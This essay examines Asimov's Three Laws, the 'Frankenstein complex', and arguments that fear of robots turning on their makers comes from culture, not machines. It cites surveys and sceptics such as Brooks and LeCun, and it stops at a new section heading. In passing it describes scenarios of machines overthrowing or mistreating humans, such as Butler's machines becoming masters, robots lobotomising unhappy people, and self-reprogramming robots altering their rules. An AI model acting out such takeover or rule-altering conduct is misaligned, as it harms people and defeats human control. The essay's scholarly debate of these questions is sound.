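# Do Robots Need Asimov's Laws? The Argument That Fears of Robots Turning on Their Makers Are Unfounded

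## Asimov's Three Laws and the stories they were written against

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov invented for the robots in his stories. A robot must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Asimov wrote the laws in reaction to a much older kind of story, in which an artificial being destroys its maker. Robots now weld cars, move goods around warehouses and, in several armies, carry weapons, and researchers still disagree about whether they need such laws. Some hold that the fear of robots turning on their makers comes from myth, religion and fiction, and that robots don't need built-in laws. Others reply that a capable machine can be dangerous without being malicious, or that a robot working among people needs explicit ethical rules. Still others want rules for the people who build and use robots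 instead.

"Robot" here means a machine that senses its surroundings, computes what to do, and physically acts on those surroundings. The term excludes programs without bodies, which are called agents.

### The text of the laws

Asimov first set out all three laws together in "Runaround", a story about a robot stuck between an order and its own safety, which the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction* printed in March 1942. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* entry gives the wording:

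1. A robot "may not injure a human being". Nor may it, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
2. It "must obey orders given it by human beings", unless an order would conflict with the First Law.
3. It "must protect its own existence", so long as this does not conflict with the First or Second Law.

The laws are ranked, so a robot follows the higher one when two conflict. If someone orders a robot to walk into a furnace, it walks in, because obedience outranks self-preservation. If the order is to push a man into the furnace, the robot refuses, because the First Law outranks obedience. And if the man is about to fall in by accident, the robot must try to catch him, regardless of its orders or the damage to itself. That last duty comes from the second half of the First Law, which is much more demanding than the first because the robot has to foresee injuries, whereas it can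 avoid causing them by standing still. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) describes the combined effect as making robots slaves to humans while stopping any human from using one as an accomplice in murder.

The duty to rescue was added later. "Liar!", from May 1941, contains only one law. In the magazine text, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Law of Robotics* entry, that law flatly forbids injuring a human being, even when another human orders it. Asimov credited the full set of laws to his editor, John W. Campbell, and to a conversation they had in December 1940. Campbell thought he had only put into words what Asimov's stories already assumed.

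Decades later Asimov added the Zeroth Law, which ranks above the other three. It extends the First Law to humanity as a whole, which a robot must neither injure nor, through inaction, allow to come to harm. He had hinted at it in "The Evitable Conflict" (June 1950), in which huge stationary machines do slight harm to individuals for the general good, and he stated it explicitly in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985). The Zeroth Law lets a robot injure one person for the greater benefit of everyone else, which the original laws forbade. Asimov acknowledged the difficulty in a later novel, where one of his robots admits that injury to a person can be estimated but humanity is an abstraction.

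### The plot Asimov was tired of

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the young scientist Victor Frankenstein brings an artificial man to life, is frightened and runs away from him. The creature is gentle at first, but people reject him wherever he goes, and he eventually kills Frankenstein's bride and best friend. Frankenstein dies while pursuing him.

A century later, the Czech playwright Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in *R.U.R.* (1920), short for *Rossum's Universal Robots*. In the play, a man named Rossum finds a biological method of mass-producing artificial workers, who eventually rebel and wipe out humanity. Karel's brother Josef suggested the name, from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robots* entry treats the play as a comment on slavery, class, race and social revolution, and points out that its robots are organic and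 so closer to what later writers called androids.

As a teenager, Asimov came across later magazine stories of this kind in his family's candy store in Brooklyn. In the introduction to his 1964 collection *The Rest of the Robots* (excerpted by the University of Michigan), he summed up the genre by writing "robots were created and destroyed their creator" three times, and called it a "dull hundred-times-told tale". He objected to the moral as much as to the repetition. The stories followed the pattern of Faust, the scholar who bargains with the devil for knowledge and suffers for it. Asimov was interested in science, and he resented the suggestion that making a thinking machine is a crime and that the machine's revolt is the punishment.

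Asimov gave the name "Frankenstein complex" to the expectation that an artificial being will turn on its maker. The term first appears in his story "Little Lost Robot" (March 1947), and elsewhere he defined it as "the unreasoning human fear of robots". It differs from the better-known "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. The roboticist Robin Murphy explains in Robohub's *The original "I, Robot" had a Frankenstein complex* (2022) that the Frankenstein complex concerns what people believe intelligent robots will do, whatever they look like. Murphy adds that there is endless debate about whether people really have such a complex.

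Asimov's account of the magazines flatters him somewhat. Some robots were of the kind he disliked, such as the one in Harl Vincent's "Rex" (1934), which takes over the world and sets about remaking mankind in its own image. But sympathetic robots were already common when he started. Eando Binder's "I, Robot", about a kindly machine that people misjudge because they are thinking of Frankenstein, appeared in January 1939, more than a year before Asimov's first robot story, and Asimov's publisher later took its title for his best-known collection. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Frankenstein Monster* entry calls Asimov's version of events "a trifle disingenuous" for this reason, and its entry on robots finds little sign of a Frankenstein complex in the robot stories of around 1940. Stories of robots turning on their makers were less dominant in the fiction of the day than Asimov later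 suggested, which weakens the case for citing science fiction as proof of a universal dread.

### A robot as "simply another artifact"

Asimov's alternative was to treat the robot as a product. In a passage that Aberystwyth University quotes, he pointed out that knives have hilts, stairs have banisters, electric wiring has insulation and pressure cookers have safety valves, because people try to reduce the danger of everything they make. He saw a robot as "simply another artifact", no more of a trespass on God's territory than any other. He accepted that knowledge has its dangers, but thought the sensible response was to use more knowledge as a barrier against them. *A Question of Responsibility* (Waldrop, 1987) repeats his description of his own robots as "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers".

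The Three Laws are a safety feature, like the hilt of a knife. In a 1980 essay quoted in *Asimov's Robots Live On Twenty Years After His Death* (Brown, 2012), Asimov wrote that he did not want robots to be sympathetic merely because they were nice. He thought a robot should meet safety standards like any other machine, and his were sympathetic "because they couldn't help it". He later argued that the laws hold for tools in general. A tool must be safe to use, must do its job unless that would hurt the user, and must stay in one piece unless the job or somebody's safety requires its destruction. For example, some household circuit breakers cut the power when current may be leaking through a person. The Second Law gives way to the First here, because the appliance stops working to protect whoever is holding it.

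Asimov rejected the idea that an artificial mind will rebel simply because it is artificial, but he still wanted the laws. He assumed that robots, like any strong machine, would pose ordinary hazards, and he thought engineers could deal with them. The laws were a safety feature, like the handle on a knife.

It is less clear how far Asimov expected real robots to follow his laws. In an essay quoted in Giant Freakin Robot's *Isaac Asimov’s Robot Visions Is Truly Visionary*, he called them "both necessary and sufficient for human safety", but allowed that people might know of the laws and still feel "an ineradicable fear and distrust". But Murphy (2023), in *A retrospective of Isaac Asimov at 102 and his Three Laws*, maintains that even Asimov did not expect every robot to be subject to them, or think that every robot should be. His fiction is not an endorsement of the laws either, since in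 many of his plots they produce a result that nobody wanted. He remarked with relief that they had "just enough ambiguity" for him to keep writing stories.

The comparison with a knife also has a weak point. A hilt, banister or safety valve needs no intelligence to work, but Asimov's safeguard depends on the same intelligence it is meant to make safe. To obey the First Law, a robot has to identify the human beings around it and work out what would injure them before the injury happens.

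### From the magazines to the factory floor

Asimov's stories matter to engineers because engineers read them, including Joseph Engelberger. At a party in 1956, Engelberger met the inventor George Devol, who had filed a patent application for a programmable arm under the name "Programmed Article Transfer" and was not sure how to sell it. *How Robots Left the Lab and Started Helping Humans*, in Smithsonian magazine, cites a trade association's account that Engelberger said, "Sounds like a robot to me". The two men turned the arm into the Unimate, the first industrial robot, which joined a General Motors production line in New Jersey in 1961. At 84, Engelberger told Westfair Online that he had read everything Asimov wrote. He said Asimov had speculated that such a machine was possible, "and I said, 'Why don't I go ahead and build it?'" He also insisted on the word "robot", and The New York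 Review of Books quotes him as saying that he was not going to have any fun "unless it was a robot". He asked Asimov to write the foreword to his robotics manual.

Engelberger could not have read *I, Robot* as a teenager, although Clarke quotes the often-repeated claim that his fascination began that way. The book came out in 1950, when Engelberger was 25, according to the date of birth in the Association for Advancing Automation's *A Tribute to Joseph Engelberger The Father of Robotics*. If he read Asimov in his teens, he read the stories in magazines.

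The trade association also credits the Three Laws with a practical effect. It reports that Engelberger took from them a principle of doing no harm and looked for work that was hurting people. The Unimate's first job was in die casting, where it lifted red-hot metal parts and put them into cooling liquid, which men had previously done with tongs. General Motors soon had 450 robots doing this. Asimov influenced Engelberger's choice of where to use the machine, but the First Law was not part of its design. The Unimate repeated instructions stored on a magnetic drum and could not distinguish a person from a metal part.

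### Two questions and three kinds of law

People who argue about Asimov's laws tend to treat two questions as one. The first is whether robots are at all likely to turn on their makers or otherwise do them grave harm. The second is whether laws built into the robots would help. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, and people have defended all four combinations of answers.

Asimov thought that fears of robots turning on their makers were unfounded but that robots still needed laws. *Do We Need Asimov's Laws?*, a 2014 essay by Ulrike Barthelmess and Ulrich Furbach, is the plainest statement of the sceptical case. It argues that the fear is inherited from Western culture and that the laws have no purpose without it.

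Michael Anissimov, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Californian think tank devoted to making AI safe, took the danger seriously but thought laws were the wrong remedy. He argued that any set of rules has conflicts and grey areas, and that a robot able to reprogram itself might alter those rules in ways nobody foresaw. In a 2004 essay that Brown quotes, he wrote that "it's not so straightforward to convert a set of statements into a mind" that believes them. He wanted researchers to build an AI that cared about humanity to begin with. Jack Williamson had explored a similar worry in "With Folded Hands ..." (1947), in which robots directed to serve people and guard them from harm obey so thoroughly that they tranquillise or lobotomise anyone who is unhappy.

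In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot", Peter Bogert expresses the remaining view, that the fear is reasonable and the laws are the answer to it. A company has built several robots without the second half of the First Law, which alarms his colleague, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin. Bogert concedes that her Frankenstein complex "has a certain justification—hence the First Law in the first place", a line quoted in Wiktionary's *Frankenstein complex* entry. Calvin fears that a robot under the shortened law could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decline to do so.

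The phrase "laws for robots" is itself confusing because it has at least three meanings. Asimov's are built-in laws, which the robot itself represents and applies when it chooses an action. A rule for builders is a duty on the people who design, sell, deploy or operate a robot, and it may be a statute, a technical standard or a professional code. A robot could comply with such a rule without having any concept of rules. Engelberger's decision to start with die casting was in keeping with this approach, though it was voluntary. In 2009, Murphy and David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, made the idea explicit with three replacement laws. The first starts from the fact that humans deploy robots and requires the whole system of people and machines to meet high safety and ethical standards.

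A ban is different again, because it forbids people to make or use some kind of robot. The case for bans is clearest when the machine's purpose is to cause harm. In December 1944 *Astounding* remarked that the "robot bomb", the pilotless flying bomb that Germany was then launching, violated all three of Asimov's laws one after another. Engineers could not have fixed this by installing the First Law, because a flying bomb that will not injure anyone is useless as a weapon. People who object to such a weapon have to take their objections to the governments that order it.

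## The case that fear of robots comes from culture, not from robots

Barthelmess and Furbach (2014), in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?*, ask why machines in films and novels so often go mad or seize power. They blame European religion and history, and they think Asimov conceded too much. If the maker of a robot has to install laws to protect himself, then robots must be dangerous in general, and they don't believe that. In steps, their argument runs as follows:

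1. People imagined and built artificial beings for centuries, and the makers showed no fear of them.
2. The fear has other sources, mainly the religious ban on creating life and the misery of early industrialization.
3. Japan, which had neither, is at ease with robots.
4. Robots are therefore no real menace.
5. Asimov's laws are there to protect people from that menace, so nobody needs to teach them to robots.

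The first three steps are about history and take up nearly all of the essay. The fourth is about machines, and Barthelmess and Furbach support it with little more than the remark that cars already brake for obstacles even though nobody has installed the First Law in them. They make an exception for armed robots, which they would ban.

### Makers who were not afraid

Their oldest example comes from Homer's *Iliad*, in which the lame smith god Hephaestus has golden handmaids who look like living women, can think and speak, and follow his orders in the workshop. Barthelmess and Furbach compare them to the assistance systems in modern cars and aircraft. In another Greek myth, the sculptor Pygmalion carves a woman out of ivory and falls in love with her. The goddess Aphrodite brings her to life, and the couple have a family.

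Barthelmess and Furbach then turn to real inventors and find no hint that any of them expected danger from their machines. Leonardo da Vinci designed a programmable vehicle, a roaring mechanical lion and an android. Later craftsmen built figures that wrote letters, drew pictures or played music. The most famous machine of the period was the Mechanical Turk of 1770, a chess-playing figure that toured Europe and North America and impressed Napoleon and Benjamin Franklin. A human player was hidden inside, and the hoax lasted about fifty years. Barthelmess and Furbach suspect that people in an age devoted to reason wanted to believe in a reasoning machine.

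This evidence is weaker than it looks. Hephaestus is a god and Pygmalion is a character in a story, so neither can show what real makers felt. The builder of the Turk knew that a man was hidden inside it. The other machines were real but harmless. Clarke notes that craftsmen built early automata mainly for entertainment, and a clockwork figure that writes letters gives its maker nothing to fear.

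The choice of myths is also selective, because Hephaestus made more than handmaids. In one tradition he made Talos, a bronze giant who patrolled the coast of Crete and threw rocks at approaching ships until the sorceress Medea brought him down. He also made Pandora. In the Greek poet Hesiod's version, Zeus ordered Hephaestus to mould her out of earth as a punishment for mankind, and she opened the jar that let sickness and toil into the world. Talos and Pandora hurt other people, as their makers intended, rather than turning on their makers. Those people had reason to be afraid, even though the makers may well have been calm. This puts Talos and Pandora closer to the armed robots that Barthelmess and Furbach would ban than to the rebellious robots of the magazines.

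People in the Middle Ages were not always calm either. Legends said that some scholars owned artificial heads that could speak. According to The Open University, people who believed in these heads thought they were the work of the devil. The essay does not mention this reaction. It counts against the idea of a long, untroubled age before industry, but it fits the essay's next claim, that religion taught people to be afraid.

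### The golem and the power loom

Barthelmess and Furbach rely most on the legend of the golem. In the best-known version, set in the late sixteenth century, Rabbi Löw of Prague makes a man out of clay to defend the Jews of the ghetto against attacks. The golem does the job well, but he has to be deactivated every Sabbath, and one week the rabbi forgets. The golem runs wild, and the rabbi has to destroy him.

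Barthelmess and Furbach read the story as one of punishment for trying to be like God. They connect it to the serpent in Genesis, who promises Eve that she will be like God, and to the Tower of Babel, whose builders God scatters by confusing their language. They think all the Abrahamic religions share the pattern, and they see something similar in Greek hubris, the arrogance toward the gods for which Prometheus and Niobe suffer. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, add the biblical ban on idols and the verse in which God makes man in his own image. On this reading, anyone who makes a machine in man's image takes over God's role. They cite an Arab journalist who called the creation of robots a "God-crushing act".

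The essay proposes renaming Asimov's Frankenstein pattern after the golem. Mary Shelley's creature becomes violent because people reject him, so Barthelmess and Furbach consider him a poor example of a creation that was bound to go wrong. But they get Asimov's complaint backwards, describing the stock plot as one in which the creator destroys the robot. Asimov was tired of robots that destroyed their creators. The golem story does end the way they describe, with the human back in charge.

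The religious reading doesn't fit the golem story very well. The trouble starts because Rabbi Löw skips a shutdown procedure, not because God punishes him. An Aberystwyth University page groups the golem with Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. Neither creation has a will of its own, and in both tales people eventually regain control. Both are about accidents with a powerful servant, which someone with no religion could also worry about. Asimov, whom the same page quotes, thought that a machine becomes frightening "in exact proportion" as human control over it decreases. The religious reading also has trouble with Pygmalion, since he makes a human being and a goddess rewards him for it.

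The second source of fear in the essay is the Industrial Revolution. Barthelmess and Furbach describe people leaving the countryside for growing cities, where working and living conditions became much worse and machines came to dominate large groups of workers. The Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, fought back by smashing machinery, and they clashed with the army. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime, and some Luddites were executed.

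This is the strongest part of the history, but it fits poorly with the conclusion. The Luddites objected to employers who used machines to cut wages and do without skilled workers, and by the essay's own account life did get worse. Their fear came from experience, and they did not think the looms would attack them. If Europeans are wary of robots because their ancestors lost their livelihoods to machines, they have learned something true about what can happen when owners install machines, even if it has nothing to do with robots revolting.

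At least one Victorian, Samuel Butler, used an argument to get from factory machines to the fear of being overthrown. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller reaches a country that has destroyed almost all its advanced machinery. A scholar there had persuaded the citizens that machines were developing much faster than animals or plants ever had, that people already spent their lives tending them, and that the machines would end up as the masters. Butler had tried out the idea in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. He was a satirist, and readers have never been sure how seriously he meant it. Still, the scholar's case rests on evolution and rates of improvement. Industrialization may have prompted it, as Barthelmess and Furbach would expect, but unlike a legend, it gives reasons that readers can check step by step.

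### Human pride and the uncanny valley

Barthelmess and Furbach also draw on psychology, beginning with the historian Bruce Mazlish. Mazlish thought that Western people had long supported their self-importance with four sharp divisions, which he called discontinuities. They believed that the Earth was at the centre of the universe, that God had created humans separately from animals, that the mind was rational and under its owner's control, and that minds worked on different principles from machines. Copernicus removed the first belief, Darwin the second and Freud the third. Intelligent machines are now removing the fourth, and according to this argument, people resent robots as one more blow to their standing.

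The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori described the uncanny valley in 1970. He drew a graph of how familiar a robot seems against how human it looks. Familiarity rises at first, because a robot with a face is more appealing than a bare robot arm. It drops sharply just short of full human likeness and recovers only when the likeness is nearly perfect. Movement makes the drop deeper. Film studios have run into the same problem with computer-animated characters that look almost real.

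The essay gives two possible explanations for unease about almost-human robots. One is terror management theory, which holds that people cope with knowing they will die by holding on to a shared view of the world. In experiments, reminders of death made people warmer toward those who shared their beliefs and cooler toward those who threatened them. An almost-human robot may remind people of death while also being an outsider. The other explanation is that people dislike things that don't fit clearly into one category. The Book of Leviticus forbids pork because pigs have cloven hooves but don't chew the cud, and zombies are human but not alive. An android falls between objects and people, so it confuses a category that people themselves belong to.

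Mazlish describes injured pride and Mori describes a reaction to appearances, but the Frankenstein complex is a fear of what robots will do. A welding arm in a car plant is nowhere near the uncanny valley and can still kill someone. The two theories help explain why androids make people uneasy, but they largely don't explain the belief that robots will revolt.

### Japan as the test case

If religion and industrial misery produced the fear, a country with a different religion and less industrial misery should have less of it. Barthelmess and Furbach use Japan as their example. Its best-loved comic-book hero is Astro Boy, a good robot, and in 2007 the foreign ministry named him an envoy for safe overseas travel. The roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro built a copy of himself that can replace him in meetings. Shinto, Japan's traditional religion, allows that objects can have spirits and has no rule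 against creating life. In 1928 the robotics pioneer Makoto Nishimura called artificial humans the grandchildren of nature, since humans are its children. Barthelmess and Furbach add that industrialization came late to Japan and raised living standards, so the country had no need for a Luddite movement.

MacDorman and colleagues use Mazlish's work to develop the comparison. In Buddhist or neo-Confucian thought, the Earth is one of a vast number of worlds, humankind did not come from a single act of creation, the mind is as restless as a wild monkey, and mind and matter are not separate. A robot double would therefore threaten a Japanese person's sense of self less than a Westerner's.

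There are also reasons to doubt that religion explains Japan's acceptance of robots. Japanese companies that brought in robots usually retrained their workers, while American companies more often dismissed them, so Japanese workers had less to lose. When MacDorman's group interviewed Japanese robotics researchers, the researchers often cited Shinto as the reason for Japan's acceptance of robots, but none of them admitted to believing in it. Even Astro Boy is rejected by the scientist who builds him to replace a dead son, much as Victor Frankenstein rejects his creature, though Astro Boy goes on to fight crime.

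To find out whether attitudes differ, MacDorman and colleagues emailed random samples of professors at Indiana University and at Osaka University. The participants included 479 Americans and 237 Japanese. They filled in a questionnaire and took implicit association tests, which measure how closely people link two ideas by timing them. In one round a participant presses the same key for robots and for weapons, and in another the same key for humans and for weapons. Someone who is faster in the first round links robots with weapons more closely. The resulting score, called D, is zero if the two rounds take equally long. About 95% of the Japanese participants were men, so the fairest comparison is among men:

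| Average score, men only | Osaka | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers robots to people (−3 to +3) | −1.76 | −2.23 |
| Feels warm toward robots (−5 to +5) | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Finds robots more threatening than people (−3 to +3) | −0.43 | −0.86 |
| Finds robots safe (−5 to +5) | 0.02 | −0.51 |
| Links robots with weapons (D) | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Both groups preferred people to robots, and both considered people the greater threat. In another timed test, which used pleasant and unpleasant words, men at the two universities had identical scores, and both groups linked people more closely with the pleasant words. Barthelmess and Furbach admit that this study goes against them. They write that it could not prove any differences, and suggest that professors may have been too educated to be typical. This slightly understates their case, since there were differences, mostly in the expected direction. But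 a difference of half a point on a seven-point scale does not show that one nation is at ease with robots and the other dreads them. The stronger American association of robots with weapons may not come from older cultural attitudes either, since MacDorman and colleagues point out that American money for robotics has gone more into defence, and Japanese money into robots for social uses.

Other surveys give even less support to a simple contrast between Japan and the West. MacDorman and colleagues summarize two by Christoph Bartneck's group, which used a standard questionnaire on negative attitudes toward robots. The 2005 survey compared Chinese, Dutch and Japanese participants, and the Japanese were the most concerned about robots' effect on society. The 2007 survey added Germans, Mexicans and Americans. The Americans were the most positive about dealing with robots and the Mexicans the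 most negative, although Mexico is as Christian as the United States. The Japanese were again worried, especially about the emotional side of dealing with robots, and Bartneck's group suggested that seeing more robots had made them more aware of robots' shortcomings. Many participants came from online robot forums and similar groups, so the results may not hold for whole countries.

Comparisons between Japan and Britain have given conflicting results. In a study that asked 335 people in the two countries open-ended questions about humanoid robots, the British were on the whole less negative than the Japanese, though they objected to robots doing work that calls for empathy, care or independent decisions. Syrdal, Nomura and Dautenhahn helped develop the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire from answers like these. They took the name from Kaplan, who in 2004 had contrasted Japan with the West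 using myths and novels. Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn later used the questionnaire in an online survey, *Differences on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK*, and found the British more negative than the Japanese. Syrdal and colleagues warn that cross-cultural results conflict, particularly when researchers compare raw scores on a scale. People in different countries may use the ends of a scale differently.

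The essay has better support for a narrower point, that culture affects how comfortable people are with humanlike robots. Researchers who compared Americans and Japanese in 2022 found that Americans became less comfortable as robots grew more humanlike in body and mind, while the Japanese did not. The Japanese participants were also more willing to attribute a mind and a soul to robots, roughly as the argument from Shinto predicts. But this evidence, too, is about comfort with androids, not whether robots will rebel.

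The evidence about Asia also comes almost entirely from Japan. Goethe-Institut's *Why are humans scared of robots?*, written by a clinical psychologist, praises Kaplan for sticking to one country, because attitudes across the East vary too much for a single comparison. For China, Rees, in *Uncanny Valets*, cites a 2018 survey in which 65% of respondents expected robots and AI to improve job opportunities, but people who are hopeful about work can still worry about control. The writer Thomas Ramge has sorted the world's robots into European enemies, American servants, Chinese colleagues and Japanese friends, but Goethe-Institut's *Culture shock in the robot age* doubts that research supports such strict divisions. There isn't much research to go on. As recently as 2023, *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, by Yam, Tan and colleagues, found culture "surprisingly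 absent" from the psychology of technology.

In some surveys, Japanese people worry about robots as much as people in Western countries do, even though Japan had neither the Book of Genesis nor the Luddites. That makes it hard to treat those two influences as the main cause of the worry.

### Fiction as the source of the fear

Lee McCauley, a robotics researcher at the University of Memphis, puts more of the blame on modern storytellers. In 2007 he described the Frankenstein complex as the public's fear of technologies that enter territory people regard as God's, and he complained that several writers had made their names partly by encouraging it. He called the fear unfounded and argued against the idea of a robot rebellion, but he expected public fear to be the biggest obstacle to intelligent robots. While preparing this work, he emailed other researchers about Asimov's laws and blamed the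 fear on the media, above all Hollywood. The email is reproduced in the University of Memphis' *The 3 Laws of Robotics*.

In one of the replies, Aaron Sloman, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Birmingham, argued directly against the fear. He wrote that intelligent machines were very unlikely to treat people worse than people already treat each other, and that humans are among the things on Earth most worth fearing. He also expected most threats from robots in the foreseeable future to be tiny compared with those from chemical plants or nuclear power stations, partly because progress in AI was so hard. A machine can be less cruel than a person and still be dangerous, though the comparison with human cruelty gives some perspective. Sloman's point about slow progress was a judgement about the field in 2006, and it becomes weaker as machines improve.

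McCauley thought little of the fear of robots but still wanted safeguards, a position close to Asimov's. He thought roboticists should hold themselves to something like the Hippocratic oath, and he suggested safety constraints for intelligent robots. Barthelmess and Furbach share his low opinion of the fear but draw a different conclusion.

The evidence that films make people afraid of robots is mixed. In the study by MacDorman and colleagues, professors who knew nothing about robots felt warmer toward them (1.53 on a scale from −5 to +5) than those with some knowledge (0.45). The researchers suggest that people without experience picture the lifelike characters of popular culture, while people with experience picture programmable machinery. If fiction mainly taught dread, the professors who knew nothing about robots should have felt less warm toward them. Green's *Movies May Ease Fear of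 Robots, Study Finds* reports a similar finding from Pennsylvania State University, where researchers asked 379 adults aged 60 to 86 to name up to three films featuring robots and describe their feelings about those robots. Familiarity with film robots seemed to ease older people's fears, even though *The Terminator*, about a robot assassin, was among the films they named most often.

Some scholars of culture think the monsters in these films are mainly about people. Szollosy (2017), in *Freud, Frankenstein and our fear of robots*, uses the psychoanalytic idea of projection, in which people attribute their own unwanted feelings to something else. On this view, audiences are uneasy about science and cold reason making human life less human, and they project that unease onto robots. Szollosy thinks people probably aren't afraid of the robots that exist now. An anthropologist in the University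 of Cambridge's *We ask the experts* likewise holds that the fear comes from how makers of robots copy and represent human beings, and isn't inherent in the machines. Tlili (2025), in *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, interprets AI in a similar way, as a monster onto which societies project both their anxieties and their hopes. Yet Tlili also calls for regulation, which shows that someone can trace a fear to culture and still think there is something to guard against.

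In surveys, the most common fear about robots is that they will take jobs. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reports that in a British Science Association poll of the British public, 60% expected robots and AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years, and 36% thought that AI threatened the long-term survival of humanity. The poll is now a decade old, and the second question was about AI in general, not only robots. Even then, far more people expected job losses, as the Luddites did, than held the worry closest to the one in *Frankenstein*, that a creation will turn on its maker.

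### Whether a belief's origin makes it false

Even if this history is right, and Europeans fear robots only because of Genesis, the golem and the cotton mill, robots might still be dangerous. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he arrived at the structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth, and he was right that benzene is a ring. To get from step two of the argument to step four, Barthelmess and Furbach need evidence about robots, which the history of culture cannot supply.

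The early makers' calm doesn't show that fear of robots is unfounded, because how dangerous a machine is depends on what it can do. Leonardo's mechanical lion could not plan, learn or overpower anyone. Makers are also unreliable judges of new hazards. The first people to work with X-rays, in the 1890s, were mostly calm about them, and some lost fingers or died of cancer.

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci considers the same kind of inference about hopes for intelligent machines. In *Engineering Prophecies*, he finds deep connections between religious prophecy and the predictions of technologists such as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, who expect these machines to bring humans something like immortality. Geraci thinks the resemblance is a reason for doubt, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. But he also notes that Kurzweil and Moravec appeal to actual technical achievements,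 and a critic has to answer that evidence on its own terms. Barthelmess and Furbach end their essay with Kurzweil's forecast that by 2045 technology will have advanced beyond human understanding and people will merge with machines. They don't ask whether that hope has religious roots too, though such roots should discredit it if they discredit the fear of robots.

The essay also shifts between two meanings of "menace". Most of it is about robots that turn on people, but step five requires that robots pose no danger of any kind that the laws might reduce. Asimov did not expect a revolt either, and he wanted the laws to guard against ordinary hazards.

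A more modest version of their argument survives these objections. If people would have come to fear robots whether or not robots were dangerous, then the fear is not evidence that robots are dangerous, or that they are safe. The popularity of the belief adds no evidence, because people who got it from the same film didn't reach it independently. Anyone who predicts a revolt therefore has to give reasons that would convince someone who had never heard of Frankenstein, and until they do, the sceptic is entitled to remain unconvinced.

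This reply works well against people whose only argument is that everyone knows how these stories end. But it doesn't answer Butler's scholar, or anyone else who argues from how machines develop and what they can do. It also addresses only the prediction of a revolt. A company that wants to put a strong machine next to people still has to show that the machine is safe, regardless of how the public feels about it or why.

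## The case that machines have no motive to turn on their makers

An argument about how machines work might show that robots are safe, which the history of myths and factories cannot do. Bryson and Kime offered such an argument in *Just Another Artifact* in 1998. Their title is close to Asimov's description of a robot, and like him they classed thinking machines with other things people make. They were arguing with fellow scientists as much as with the public. At a 1995 workshop at Tufts University, participants discussed a future in which machines made all the critical decisions and inevitably decided that humanity was not worth supporting. When Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), suggested that this might not happen, somebody called him "conservative".

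Brooks has made the case ever since, and others have joined him. The British roboticist Alan Winfield (2014), in *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster*, says flatly that people who expect ever-cleverer machines to overwhelm humanity are wrong. Between them, the sceptics make three claims:

- Machines have no motive of their own to harm people or rule over them.
- Machines capable of doing so are a long way off.
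- If a machine starts to go wrong, engineers will notice and correct it.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a machine with no ambition could arrive next year, and its engineers could miss a serious fault in it. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) made part of this point in a reply to Brooks by separating whether machines will have a will of their own from when they will arrive. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute, where Anissimov worked.) The distinction matters more now because AI progress since 2023 has very different implications for each claim.

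### Why intelligence need not bring ambition

Bryson and Kime begin by arguing that people mistakenly define themselves by language, mathematics and reason, which they have long used to set themselves apart from animals. When a machine does sums or produces sentences, people therefore see it as something like a person and assume it shares the rest of human nature, a mistake Bryson and Kime call over-identification. Humans are the only highly intelligent beings most people have in mind, and they are notorious for wanting power, so people assume that any intelligent system will want it too.

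The desire for power is separate from intelligence, and evolution happened to combine the two in the human mind. IBM's chess computer could beat nearly everyone, yet nothing in its program represented power or human society, except perhaps the values it assigned to pieces and positions. A calculator does arithmetic that nobody could do unaided, and it would be ludicrous to say that it desires anything. A programmer can easily make a computer announce that it wants to rule the world, but the announcement isn't evidence that the computer wants to.

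Two decades later the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer then at Facebook, added evidence from animals. Their *Scientific American* article *Don't Fear the Terminator* defines intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. The goal has to come from something other than intelligence. In animals it came from natural selection, which favoured those that survived and reproduced. Among primates, intelligence also helped individuals rise in social rank, so people came to associate intelligence with dominance. Other intelligent animals don't fit this pattern. Orangutans live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate in close groups with no clear hierarchy. The males of both species do fight over mates, which leads Zador and LeCun to connect dominance with testosterone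 more than with intelligence.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Shermer (2017), similarly accused writers of AI dystopias of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. According to Business Insider, LeCun also told the Financial Times that even among humans, intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate, citing Albert Einstein as an example. He has compared future machines to a politician's staff, who are often smarter than their boss and mostly don't want to replace him. He thinks a machine would have a drive to dominate only if somebody built it in.

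The argument is only that intelligence alone is no reason to expect a machine to seek power or revolt. These examples don't prove that no machine ever could, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

The argument does not settle whether robots need laws. Barthelmess and Furbach thought a robot with no urge to rebel needs none. But if a machine has only the goals people give it, the choice of those goals matters a great deal. Zador and LeCun, starting from much the same premise, cite Asimov's First Law with approval, because people can give a safe goal to a machine that will serve any goal they set. McCauley also rejected the idea of a revolt but wanted safeguards.

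### Other sources of a motive

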